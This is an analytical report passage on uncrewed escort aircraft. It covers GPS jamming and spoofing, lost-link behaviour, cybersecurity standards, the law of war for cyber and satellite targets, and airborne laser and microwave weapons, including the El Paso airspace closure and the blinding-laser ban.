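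GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, so a much weaker transmitter nearby can drown out their signals. IATA measures how often this happens using data that airliners record automatically. Aircraft lost GPS 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 times in 2024 and 57.1 times in 2025.

Spoofing seems to be growing faster than jamming. IATA (2026) also collects incident reports, in which jamming rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025 and spoofing by 193%. Some of the rise in spoofing could reflect crews learning to recognise it, because IATA was still developing a way to detect it in the recorded data. RTÉ cites industry figures of more than 430,000 jamming and spoofing incidents in 2024.

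The war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began in 2026, made the Gulf one of the worst areas for jamming and spoofing. RTÉ reports that more than 700 flights there had experienced suspected spoofing by March. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reports that in November jamming near the Strait of Hormuz was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day, and that shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation.

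Interference is also common far from any front line. IATA-ALTA's *GNSS Signal Interference LATAM-CAR Region* (2026) reports a significant increase over Mexico, Panama, Colombia, Venezuela and the Caribbean since September 2025. On 9 November 2026, a disruption affected dozens of aircraft over and around the Netherlands (Noëth, *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*, 2026).

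These figures show how much interference there is, but not how often an escort would lose track of its position. Military receivers can use encrypted signals that are hard to forge and antennas that reduce the effect of jamming, but an enemy would jam an escort harder than anyone jams an airliner.

Losing satellite navigation can disrupt communications too. *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Iran briefly cut its population off from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, by spoofing the terminals. Starlink terminals normally use GPS to work out where they are. An air force could therefore lose GPS and a satellite link from the same cause, even if it had counted them as independent systems.

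### What an escort does when its link fails

Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. Suppose the pilot's radio and an enemy jammer are equally powerful, and the escort is 50 kilometres from the pilot and 100 from the jammer. The pilot's signal then reaches the escort four times as strong as the jamming, since (100/50)² = 4. If the escort flies another 50 kilometres towards the jammer, the distances are reversed and the jamming is four times as strong as the signal. Directional antennas can help, but an escort far ahead of the pilot, where air forces most want it, is still likely to lose its link first.

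Engineers have to decide in advance what the escort will do then, which they call its lost-link behaviour. Air forces keep the real settings secret, but a plausible sequence is:

1. The escort waits for a set time, perhaps 30 seconds, and tries its other radios, since many interruptions are short. At 250 metres per second it covers 7.5 kilometres in that time.
2. It climbs, in case a hill or the curve of the Earth is blocking the signal.
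3. If it still has no contact, it returns to base or to an agreed waiting area, by a route that friendly forces know.
4. Alternatively, it continues the task it already had, if the commander allowed this before take-off.
5. From the moment the link fails, it holds fire unless a person has already approved the attack or set a narrow exception.

Climbing extends an aircraft's radio range. For two antennas at heights h₁ and h₂ in metres, the longest unobstructed radio path is about 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres. An escort at 500 metres can reach a ground antenna 20 metres high from about 110 kilometres away, while one at 9,000 metres can reach it from about 410 kilometres. However, enemy radars can also detect the higher escort from much further away, and extra height does little against a jammer with a clear line of sight to it.

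Returning to base is the safest response to a lost control link over friendly territory, but in a war it lets an enemy remove a $30 million aircraft from the fight just by jamming the link. If an uncrewed escort always turned back after 30 seconds without contact, the enemy would only need to jam it for slightly longer than that. An escort that stays and looks for new targets is harder to defeat this way, but nobody can correct its mistakes while the link is down.

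A commander can choose something in between. The escort could keep scouting or acting as a decoy with its weapons locked, so the pilot would lose some firepower to jamming but not the whole aircraft. It could also finish an attack on an approved target, provided its own sensors have tracked the target continuously and the approval has not expired. Permission to shoot down missiles aimed at the formation is harder to judge, because the Patriot battery that killed two British airmen in 2003 fired after its software misidentified their aircraft as a missile.

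Changing the escort's settings for each mission would make it harder for an enemy to predict, but also harder for friendly forces, who need to recognise an aircraft that returns without a working radio. Recognition can fail even when crews can still communicate, as it did when the cruiser Gettysburg fired at returning jets.

Lost-link behaviour can itself fail. In 2010 an MQ-8 Fire Scout, an uncrewed US Navy helicopter, lost its link over Maryland, and a software fault kept it from turning back as it should have. It flew 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control. The following year Iran captured an American RQ-170 stealth drone almost intact. An Iranian engineer told a newspaper that his colleagues had jammed its link and then fed it false GPS positions, so that it landed in Iran instead of at its base. American officials blamed a malfunction,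 and public evidence does not establish which account is correct. Either way, an escort that relied on GPS to get home would be exposed to such an attack.

### Defences and what they leave open

Authentication lets a receiver check who sent a message. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If anyone has changed the message, the codes will almost certainly differ. Including the time or a running number also exposes a replayed message. But authentication cannot show that a message is true. If a decoy fools the radar plane, the plane will send a false track with a valid code. The commands that wiped the Viasat modems also came from the genuine management system.

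Segmentation divides a network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest. It probably protected Viasat's government customers. In a combined air system it could, for example, stop the laptop that reads engine data from altering the weapons software. However, air forces want combined systems because data can flow freely between their parts, so every barrier makes them somewhat less useful tactically.

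Zero trust goes further. It treats no user or device as trustworthy just because it is already inside the network, and it requires a check on every request. The Pentagon is introducing it gradually. In a presentation, Resnick (2025), who ran the effort, gave a target of 2027 for ordinary IT systems and a tentative date of 2030 for operational technology, such as the controls of machinery. He also listed weapon systems, but without a date. Escorts pose a particular problem because a jammed escort cannot check with a server whether an operator's access is still valid. Engineers would have to load permissions before take-off and decide how long they last.

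Independent navigation protects against the loss of GPS. An inertial unit works out the aircraft's position by measuring every acceleration and turn since take-off, so an enemy cannot jam it, but its error typically grows by about one nautical mile per hour. IATA found that airliners' receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover from interference, and an inertial unit might drift by about 900 metres in 30 minutes. That is accurate enough to find an airfield, but not to keep 150 metres away from another aircraft. Cameras that match the ground below to stored images can correct the drift, but they need a clear view and work poorly over the sea.

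Receivers that use several satellite systems, such as GPS and the European Galileo, are another option. IATA notes that they can improve reliability, but questions how well they would work against interference across the whole range of frequencies.

Cross-checking compares sources that should agree. If GPS suddenly places an escort 20 kilometres from where its inertial unit does, at least one of them is wrong. The check has to tolerate small differences, so a gradual deception may escape it. The sources must also be independent. Many aircraft use GPS to correct the inertial unit, and if they accept false GPS data before the check catches it, both may give the same wrong position. Records of real interference help engineers find such problems. Thomas, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Boeing’s Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI*, describe a monitor that logs each aircraft's symptoms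 and where they occurred.

The main airworthiness standard for security is DO-326A, published in Europe as ED-202A. Developers first define the system's boundary and identify harmful conditions that an attacker could cause. They rate the severity of each condition, work out how an attacker might cause it, and add protections until the authority accepts the remaining risk. Companion standards cover detailed methods and aircraft already in service.

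The standard was written for civil aircraft, and an escort would need more. It covers unauthorised electronic interaction, such as malware and forged data, but not jamming or physical attack. It is also about safe flight, so an attack that changed "airliner" to "bomber" on a pilot's screen without affecting how the escort flew might not count as an airworthiness problem.

### Why random failure is the wrong model

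Most reliability calculations in a safety case assume that parts fail by chance. A software flaw shared by several escorts can make them all fail together even without an attack, but an attacker who finds the flaw can trigger it when it will do the most harm.

A long record of safe flying is weak evidence that an aircraft is secure against cyber attack. A flaw may depend on a message that would never occur naturally, so three million hours without incident might not reveal it, but an attacker could send that message on every flight. The risk also rises as soon as an enemy learns of the flaw.

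A better approach to the safety case is to assume that an attacker will get through at each exposed point, and to identify what would still prevent a disaster. STPA suits this approach because it starts from unsafe orders, whatever their cause. Leveson and a colleague have extended it to security. Air forces also need to let skilled testers attack the system.

GAO's first broad audit of weapon cybersecurity, in 2018, found that Pentagon testers using fairly simple tools could take control of weapons and mostly escape notice, as HSToday's *Defense Dept. Just Beginning to Grapple with Scale of Weapon-Systems Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* describes. In one test, two people needed an hour to get in and a day to gain full control. GAO (2021) found that the Pentagon was testing more, but that some weapons contracts had contained no cybersecurity requirements when awarded. Officials added vague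 ones later. This matters because contractors have to deliver only what the contract specifies.

In June 2026 GAO reported that the cuts at DOT&E had also reduced its secure workspaces, which made it harder for staff to oversee classified work. Details of a weapon's cyber weaknesses are usually classified, so oversight of cyber testing may suffer more than most. Two months later the Pentagon stopped publishing its weapons testing reports, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

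In November, GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) described attackers using AI agents to carry out several stages of an attack with little human help. In one case from February, a low-skilled attacker used commercial AI services to break into devices with weak passwords. The report covers computer networks in general, and an escort should be much harder to attack than these devices. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own code. Still, a safety case that relies on attacks being too difficult or laborious will go out of date quickly.

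### Escorts that jam or hack

Air forces also want uncrewed escorts to carry out jamming and cyber attacks themselves. The US directive on autonomous weapons covers a jammer that chooses its own targets but excludes cyber capabilities. The law of war applies to both. The main danger to civilians is that the effects spread beyond the target. A transmitter that disrupted every receiver within 100 kilometres would affect about 31,400 square kilometres, an area slightly larger than Belgium.

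A crash in New Mexico on 14 May 2026 shows how hard it can be to keep civilians clear of military jamming, even in peacetime. ABC News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026) reports that the US military was jamming GPS in the area and that the aviation authorities had warned pilots beforehand. When a medical aircraft had trouble, an air traffic controller got the military to stop. The pilots then said they could see the airport and would land visually, so controllers allowed the jamming to resume. Shortly afterwards, the aircraft hit a mountain, killing all four people on board.

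Investigators have not determined the cause, and experts said that the loss of GPS alone should not bring down an aircraft. The controller in this case could contact the people running the jammers, but if an escort lost its link while jamming far ahead of its formation, nobody could turn off its jammer. Engineers could make the jammer switch itself off when the link failed, but then an enemy could disable it by jamming the link.

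Malicious code can spread further than a jamming signal. In 2017 Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with NotPetya, a program that spread to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion of damage by an American estimate. An escort that sent code into an enemy radar would be attacking a lawful target. But many countries share radar data between air defence and civil air traffic control, so the same code might also cut off the data that controllers use to keep airliners apart.

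People can also pick the wrong target. Samson and Brett count 161 cyber operations against the space sector in the Russia-Ukraine war between February 2022 and March 2025. In one, a pro-Russian group called for an attack on the Finnish satellite company ICEYE but published the address of a European Space Agency website. It is unclear whether this was a mistake.

Governments agree that a cyber operation expected to kill people or destroy objects is an attack under the law of war, but disagree about operations that only stop equipment from working. France counts these as attacks, whereas Israel requires physical damage. The Viasat modems are a difficult case because their electronics were intact and a factory reset could revive them. Wiping the modems of thousands of households looks like an unlawful attack on civilian objects under the French view, but may not have been an attack under the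 Israeli one. *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, an entry in the legal database of CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber centre in Estonia, lists several relevant scenarios but none that matches the case exactly.

### When a commercial satellite becomes a target

An enemy may be entitled to attack a commercial satellite that relays orders to an escort. Under the First Additional Protocol, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A privately owned satellite can meet both conditions through its use. As CSIS notes, Russia indicated in 2024 that American satellites such as SpaceX's could be legitimate targets.

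That claim is too broad if it covers every satellite a company owns. One satellite in a constellation of thousands may carry military messages for only a few minutes before another takes over, so destroying it might bring little military advantage. A satellite that photographs crops does not become a military objective just because its owner also sells pictures to an army. Both sides in a war can also use the same network. Russian troops used Starlink, as Ukrainian troops did, until Ukraine worked with SpaceX to block Russian access.

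Even if the satellite is a lawful target, proportionality and precaution still apply. An attacker must consider the hospitals, ships and households that depend on it, and choose a less harmful method if one would work. Jamming the military terminals near the battle would usually do less harm than disabling the satellite. Destroying it could create debris that endangers other countries' satellites for decades. Samson and Brett report that anti-satellite tests by the United States, Russia, China and India have produced 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. So far, countries have used only non-destructive methods against satellites in active conflicts.

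The protocol also requires the side that uses the satellite to take feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks. If an air force sends its escorts' orders through a network that also serves hospitals, that network is more likely to be attacked. The air force could reduce the danger by paying for separate terminals, ground stations and management systems, as Viasat's government customers apparently had. The shared satellite would remain just as much of a target, so the air force would need its own satellites for some orders.

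## Laser and microwave weapons

Directed-energy weapons use laser light or microwaves to disable a target without a projectile. A strong enough beam can do permanent damage, whereas an ordinary jammer affects a receiver only while it is transmitting. Air forces hope these weapons will let fighters and escorts destroy incoming missiles without using up their own. No air force has publicly fielded a fighter with a laser powerful enough to do this, though several armed forces have lasers on the ground or on ships.

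### How the two weapons work

A high-energy laser heats one spot on the target until it melts, burns or weakens. The light arrives almost instantly, but the beam usually has to stay on that spot for several seconds. General James Mingus of the US Army said that burning through a quarter-inch steel plate takes at least 4 kilowatts on one square centimetre, according to TWZ's *U.S. Military Laser Weapon Programs Are Facing A Reality Check*.

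Suppose a 50-kilowatt beam spreads by 10 microradians, or one centimetre per kilometre, and ignore losses in the air. At 4 kilometres the beam is 4 centimetres wide and delivers about 4 kilowatts per square centimetre, almost exactly what Mingus asked for. At 10 kilometres it is 10 centimetres wide and delivers only 0.64 kilowatts per square centimetre. An aiming error of 10 microradians would move the beam by its whole width.

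Most drones are much easier to burn than steel. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites analysts who estimate that a laser of about 100 kilowatts could stop drones, rockets and mortar shells, 300 kilowatts could stop some cruise missiles flying across the beam, and a megawatt might stop ballistic missiles. These figures are rough, since the US Army has shot down small drones with 20 kilowatts.

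A laser weapon uses far more power than it emits as light. A laser that turns a third of its power into light needs 150 kilowatts to produce a 50-kilowatt beam, and the aircraft has to get rid of the other 100 kilowatts as heat. Rob Afzal, a laser specialist at Lockheed Martin, told TWZ that "there is no room for anything on a tactical fighter". Rain, fog and dust weaken the beam, and uneven air distorts it. The air is clearer at high altitude, but the airflow around a fast aircraft also distorts the beam, and the optics have to measure and correct this distortion.

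A high-power microwave weapon sends out radio pulses that enter the target through antennas, wiring and gaps in its casing. The pulses induce currents that can make a computer restart or burn out its components. The beam is wider than a laser's, so one pulse may disable several drones, but the beam weakens quickly with distance. In 2012 an experimental Boeing missile called CHAMP flew over a test range in Utah and shut down computers in several buildings.

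### Fifty years of lasers on aircraft

The US military has tried to put lasers on aircraft since the 1970s, as Laser Wars' *The Air Force Is Giving Up on Airborne Laser Weapons (For Now)* recounts. Several worked in tests, but none entered service.

| Project | What it achieved | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne Laser Laboratory, in a converted tanker | Disabled several airborne targets in 1983 | The Air Force ended the research |
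| Advanced Tactical Laser, in a transport aircraft | Hit a ground target in 2009 | Development stopped |
| YAL-1, in a Boeing 747 | Destroyed ballistic missiles in 2010 | The Pentagon cancelled it in 2011 over cost and technical problems |
| Airborne High Energy Laser, for the AC-130J gunship | Never flew on the gunship | The Air Force dropped the flight tests in 2024 |
| SHiELD, a pod to protect fighters from missiles | Shot down missiles from the ground in 2019 | The programme ended in 2024 |

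SHiELD came closest to what an escort would need. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Research Laboratory completes successful shoot down of air-launched missiles* announced that a stand-in laser had destroyed several missiles in flight, but the laser was on the ground, and an F-15 carried only an empty pod. The test supports the claim that a laser can stop a missile, while the programme's end suggests that fitting one to a fighter is harder.

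The Air Force plans to try again with a new programme in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, according to Laser Wars' *The Air Force Is Taking Another Run at Airborne Laser Weapons*. It also asked companies for a lightweight turret, with optics about 10 centimetres across, that could keep a beam steady at Mach 0.8. *The US military wants a fleet of missile-killing laser drones* (Keller, 2026) reports that the head of the US Missile Defense Agency told Congress in April 2026 that the agency was concentrating on uncrewed aircraft, which could "thin the herd" of attacking drones.

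Germany is at an earlier stage. Newdick (2026), in *Airborne Laser Weapon For Tactical Aircraft Being Developed By Germany*, reports a contract to lay the groundwork for a laser that German combat aircraft could use against drones and cruise missiles. Directed-energy weapons for escorts are mainly concepts. Laser Wars' *The US Military Wants Laser-Armed Drones for Domestic Air Defense* describes a US Navy video from January 2025 in which imagined drone wingmen used directed energy to protect piloted aircraft.

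Ground lasers are further ahead than airborne ones because they can be heavier and run on a generator. In September 2026 the US Army gave AeroVironment a $464.8 million contract that the company called the first American production order for directed-energy weapons (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards AeroVironment nearly $500M contract for laser weapons*). CBS News (2026) reports that one Army laser on the Mexican border brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks. Military officials said drone activity fell by 75% over the same period, though smugglers may have moved or waited. At sea, the destroyer USS Preble carries a 60-kilowatt laser, which it has tested against a drone.

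Larger lasers have done less well. The Army found that heat and rough driving caused problems for 50-kilowatt lasers on Stryker armoured vehicles. In March 2026 it suspended IFPC-HEL, a much more powerful laser meant to stop cruise missiles (Meta-Defense, *The US Army suspends the IFPC-HEL system and revises its laser missile defense strategy*, 2026).

### How far away a laser can injure eyes

A bullet that misses eventually falls, but a laser beam keeps going in a straight line. To find how far it stays dangerous to eyes, take the 50-kilowatt beam again and a safe exposure of 50 watts per square metre. The beam is safe once it has spread over 50,000/50, or 1,000, square metres, which is a circle about 35.7 metres wide. In general, for power P, spread φ in radians and safe exposure E, the distance is

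r = (1/φ) × √(4P/πE)

Here φ is 0.00001, so r is about 3,570 kilometres in a vacuum.

International guidelines set an exposure limit of 50 watts per square metre for anyone looking for ten seconds or more at an infrared beam of about 1.06 micrometres, the wavelength of a common type of laser weapon. The limit is less than a twentieth of the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere because the eye focuses laser light onto a tiny spot on the retina. The light is also invisible, so people do not blink or look away. If the beam crosses a cockpit for only a quarter of a second, the limit rises to about 127 watts per square metre and the distance needed to meet it falls to about 2,240 kilometres.

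Near the ground, air greatly shortens the beam's hazard distance. If it removes 10% of the beam in every kilometre, the distance drops to roughly 70 kilometres. But an escort at 9,000 metres has most of the atmosphere below it. If a beam fired upwards from there loses only 5% as it leaves the atmosphere, the hazard distance is still almost 3,500 kilometres.

Focusing also shortens the hazard distance, because a beam focused on a nearby target spreads faster beyond it. With a mirror 30 centimetres wide and a target at 5 kilometres, the spread after the target is about 60 microradians, and the hazard distance in a vacuum is about 600 kilometres. That is still much further than an escort's crew could check for other aircraft by eye or camera.

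### Invisible damage and stray microwaves

A missile hit usually leaves wreckage, but a drone may continue on its last course after a laser burns out its camera or microwaves stop its computer. The operator could waste time attacking a disabled drone again or, worse, assume that a working one is disabled. To assess the result, which is the last step of the kill chain, the operator therefore needs evidence of how the target behaves, such as whether it still manoeuvres or transmits.

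Friendly aircraft can also suffer damage that nobody notices. A beam might weaken part of an escort's skin or dull one of its sensors without triggering a warning. The weapon should record where it pointed and for how long, so that mechanics know which aircraft to inspect.

Microwave weapons can disrupt friendly electronics across a wide area. Field strength is inversely proportional to distance, so if a weapon can only just stop a drone at 500 metres, and a friendly aircraft's navigation receiver fails at a tenth of that field strength, the receiver is at risk up to 5 kilometres away in the same direction. Regulators require airliners to withstand strong radio fields, but they wrote those rules for radars and broadcasting masts, not weapons. A pulse fired over a town might also reach medical equipment or phone masts. Tests therefore have to cover the escort that carries the weapon, the aircraft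 around it and whatever lies beyond the target.

### Clearing a shot past satellites

At 550 kilometres, where many communication satellites orbit, the example beam is 5.5 metres wide and about one and a half times as strong as sunlight. It would probably not harm a satellite's body, but it could ruin a camera pointed towards the beam.

The US military manages the risk that lasers pose to satellites under the Department of Defense's *Management of Laser Illumination of Objects in Space* (2016). Anyone in the department who wants to point a laser above the horizon registers its characteristics and planned use. Analysts then place the laser in one of three categories. Lasers in the first pose no risk to satellites and need no further clearance, those in the second normally require notice before use, and those in the third require notice and coordination.

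US Space Command's Laser Clearinghouse does much of the work of keeping lasers from hitting satellites. DEPS's *Laser Deconfliction* (2025), a description of a training course, calls the method predictive avoidance. The operator supplies a place, time and direction, and the clearinghouse works out when a satellite might cross the beam so that the operator can hold fire at those times. Large constellations leave fewer periods when a laser can be fired, as astronomers who shine lasers into the sky have found. According to NOIRLab, an American astronomy centre, communication constellations in low orbit now make up over half of all active satellites.

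This works for a planned test, but a fighter crew cannot know in advance where the next missile will come from. The instruction allows waivers and calls for a mobile, decentralised way to approve shots. An escort might carry a list of satellite orbits and check each shot itself, provided it had accurate data on its position, the time and the direction of its turret. GPS jamming could then make the safety check unreliable just when the escort needed the laser. Firing below the horizon avoids satellites but puts people on the ground in the beam's path.

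### The closure of El Paso's airspace

These weapons need a separate clearance for air traffic, which American agencies failed to arrange in February 2026. Late on 10 February, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced a ten-day closure of the airspace around El Paso, Texas, but reopened it within hours. NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) reports that medical flights had to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away.

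The Trump administration blamed a drug cartel's drone for the shutdown of El Paso airspace, but officials speaking anonymously told reporters that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had fired a laser borrowed from the Pentagon near Fort Bliss a few days earlier. ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser weapon* (2026) describes a clash between agencies over the laser's use. According to DW, the FAA and the Pentagon had planned to discuss the laser on 20 February, but the Army went ahead without the FAA's approval.

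Reports differ on what, if anything, the laser hit. NPR's source said CBP had shot down what appeared to be a party balloon, and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) also identifies the target as Mylar balloons. Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the laser hit nothing. If the target was a Mylar balloon, its shiny surface could have reflected part of the beam in an unpredictable direction.

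About two weeks later, soldiers near Fort Hancock used a laser to shoot down a drone that CBP had launched without telling the military task force on the border. The FAA closed more airspace. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy denied that poor communication had caused the El Paso closure, but Senator Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, said coordination had fallen "far below what should have happened". The evidence supports Cruz, because in both cases one agency acted without information that another had, and nobody has reported a faulty laser.

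In March officials tested the 20-kilowatt laser in New Mexico. They fired it for up to eight seconds at the body of an old Boeing 767 from the laser's maximum effective range and found no structural damage. When they flew aircraft behind simulated targets, the laser did not fire. It also shut down when it detected an unrelated airliner approaching Albuquerque. C4ISRNET's *US military eyes high energy laser dome for domestic air defense* (2026) explains that the laser checks its direction, its lock on the target and its own condition before every shot, and that any failed check blocks the shot. An escort would need this kind of interlock.

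In April the FAA (2026) and the Pentagon announced that the laser posed no "undue risk to passenger aircraft". The fuselage test is good evidence about the laser's effect on metal, but not on pilots' eyes, which a much weaker beam can injure. Protecting them depends mainly on the automatic shut-off. An aircraft with a broken transponder would be a harder test of the shut-off than an airliner broadcasting its position.

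The agreement allows firing under conditions approved in advance, so the FAA should need fewer sudden closures, as Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026) notes. But C4ISRNET points out that the agreement does not seem to settle which agency has the final say when several share the airspace. In June, a New Mexico congressman was still asking for a report on the agencies' coordination (Lopez, 2026, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport closure*).

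### Lasers that may blind

The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) came into force in 1998 and has 109 parties, including the United States. It bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. The ban covers people using the naked eye, glasses or contact lenses, but not people looking through a telescopic sight. The Federation of American Scientists summarises the protocol as leaving other combat lasers unrestricted and recognising that they may blind people by accident. Parties must still take all feasible precautions against this.

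Suppose an escort uses a laser to dazzle the infrared camera of an enemy fighter, and the beam also reaches the pilot. The protocol does not ban the laser, because its purpose is to defeat a sensor. If the pilot is blinded, that may be an accidental effect of a lawful attack. But an obvious precaution would be to choose a laser with a wavelength of 3 to 5 micrometres. Many infrared cameras work in that range, and the front of the eye absorbs the light before it reaches the retina. This would greatly reduce the danger of permanent blindness, though a strong beam could still burn the cornea. A designer who chose 1.06 micrometres without a good reason would struggle to show that the air force had taken every feasible precaution.

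The answer changes if a software update makes the escort track the cockpit instead of the camera. If the laser is strong enough to blind the pilot permanently, the new mode is evidence that blinding has become one of its combat functions, and lawyers should review it as a new weapon. The Pentagon's 2016 instruction is stricter than the protocol in one respect, because it bars the department from using any laser to blind people permanently, whatever the laser's designers intended.

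The ban does not cover temporary dazzling. The escort may lawfully dazzle the crew of an enemy fighter, even if this makes them crash, since it could lawfully shoot them down. Dazzling an airliner's pilots during a landing could kill everyone on board, so the rules on distinction and precaution apply to a dazzler as they do to a missile.

### Do these weapons push towards automatic firing?

The speed and low cost of laser weapons make it tempting to let software fire them. Light covers 10 kilometres in about 33 microseconds, and an enemy's missiles may leave a crew only seconds to respond. Firing for five seconds at 150 kilowatts uses about 0.2 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs a few cents, whereas an AIM-120 missile costs about a million dollars. A crew with a laser has less to lose by firing at everything that looks suspicious than a crew with four missiles, which has a reason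 to check each target carefully.

A laser beam travels at the speed of light, but it has to stay on the target to burn it. If each drone takes five seconds to burn and the laser needs one more to turn to the next, 20 drones take about two minutes. The main difficulty is having many targets and only one beam, so software that chooses the order of attack would help a great deal. The burning time also gives an operator a chance, which a missile does not, to notice a mistake in the first second and switch the weapon off, perhaps before it does serious damage.

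Defenders of automatic firing reply that these weapons mostly stop missiles and drones, which have nobody on board. This is a strong argument at today's power levels. The US directive already exempts some supervised defence of this kind from senior review, along with non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. But the argument depends on the software identifying the target correctly. Patriot crews were also defending against missiles when they killed friendly airmen, and they had very little time to overrule a wrong label. Near the Texas border, people chose the targets and still fired at a friendly drone and, by most accounts, a balloon.

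Automatic firing is therefore easiest to defend for small, fast objects that several sensors identify as missiles or drones, in airspace where the interlock can detect other aircraft and block the shot. It is much harder to defend once lasers are powerful enough to bring down a crewed aircraft. An air force that has approved automatic firing for a 20-kilowatt laser should review that approval before fitting a 300-kilowatt one, even if the software stays the same.
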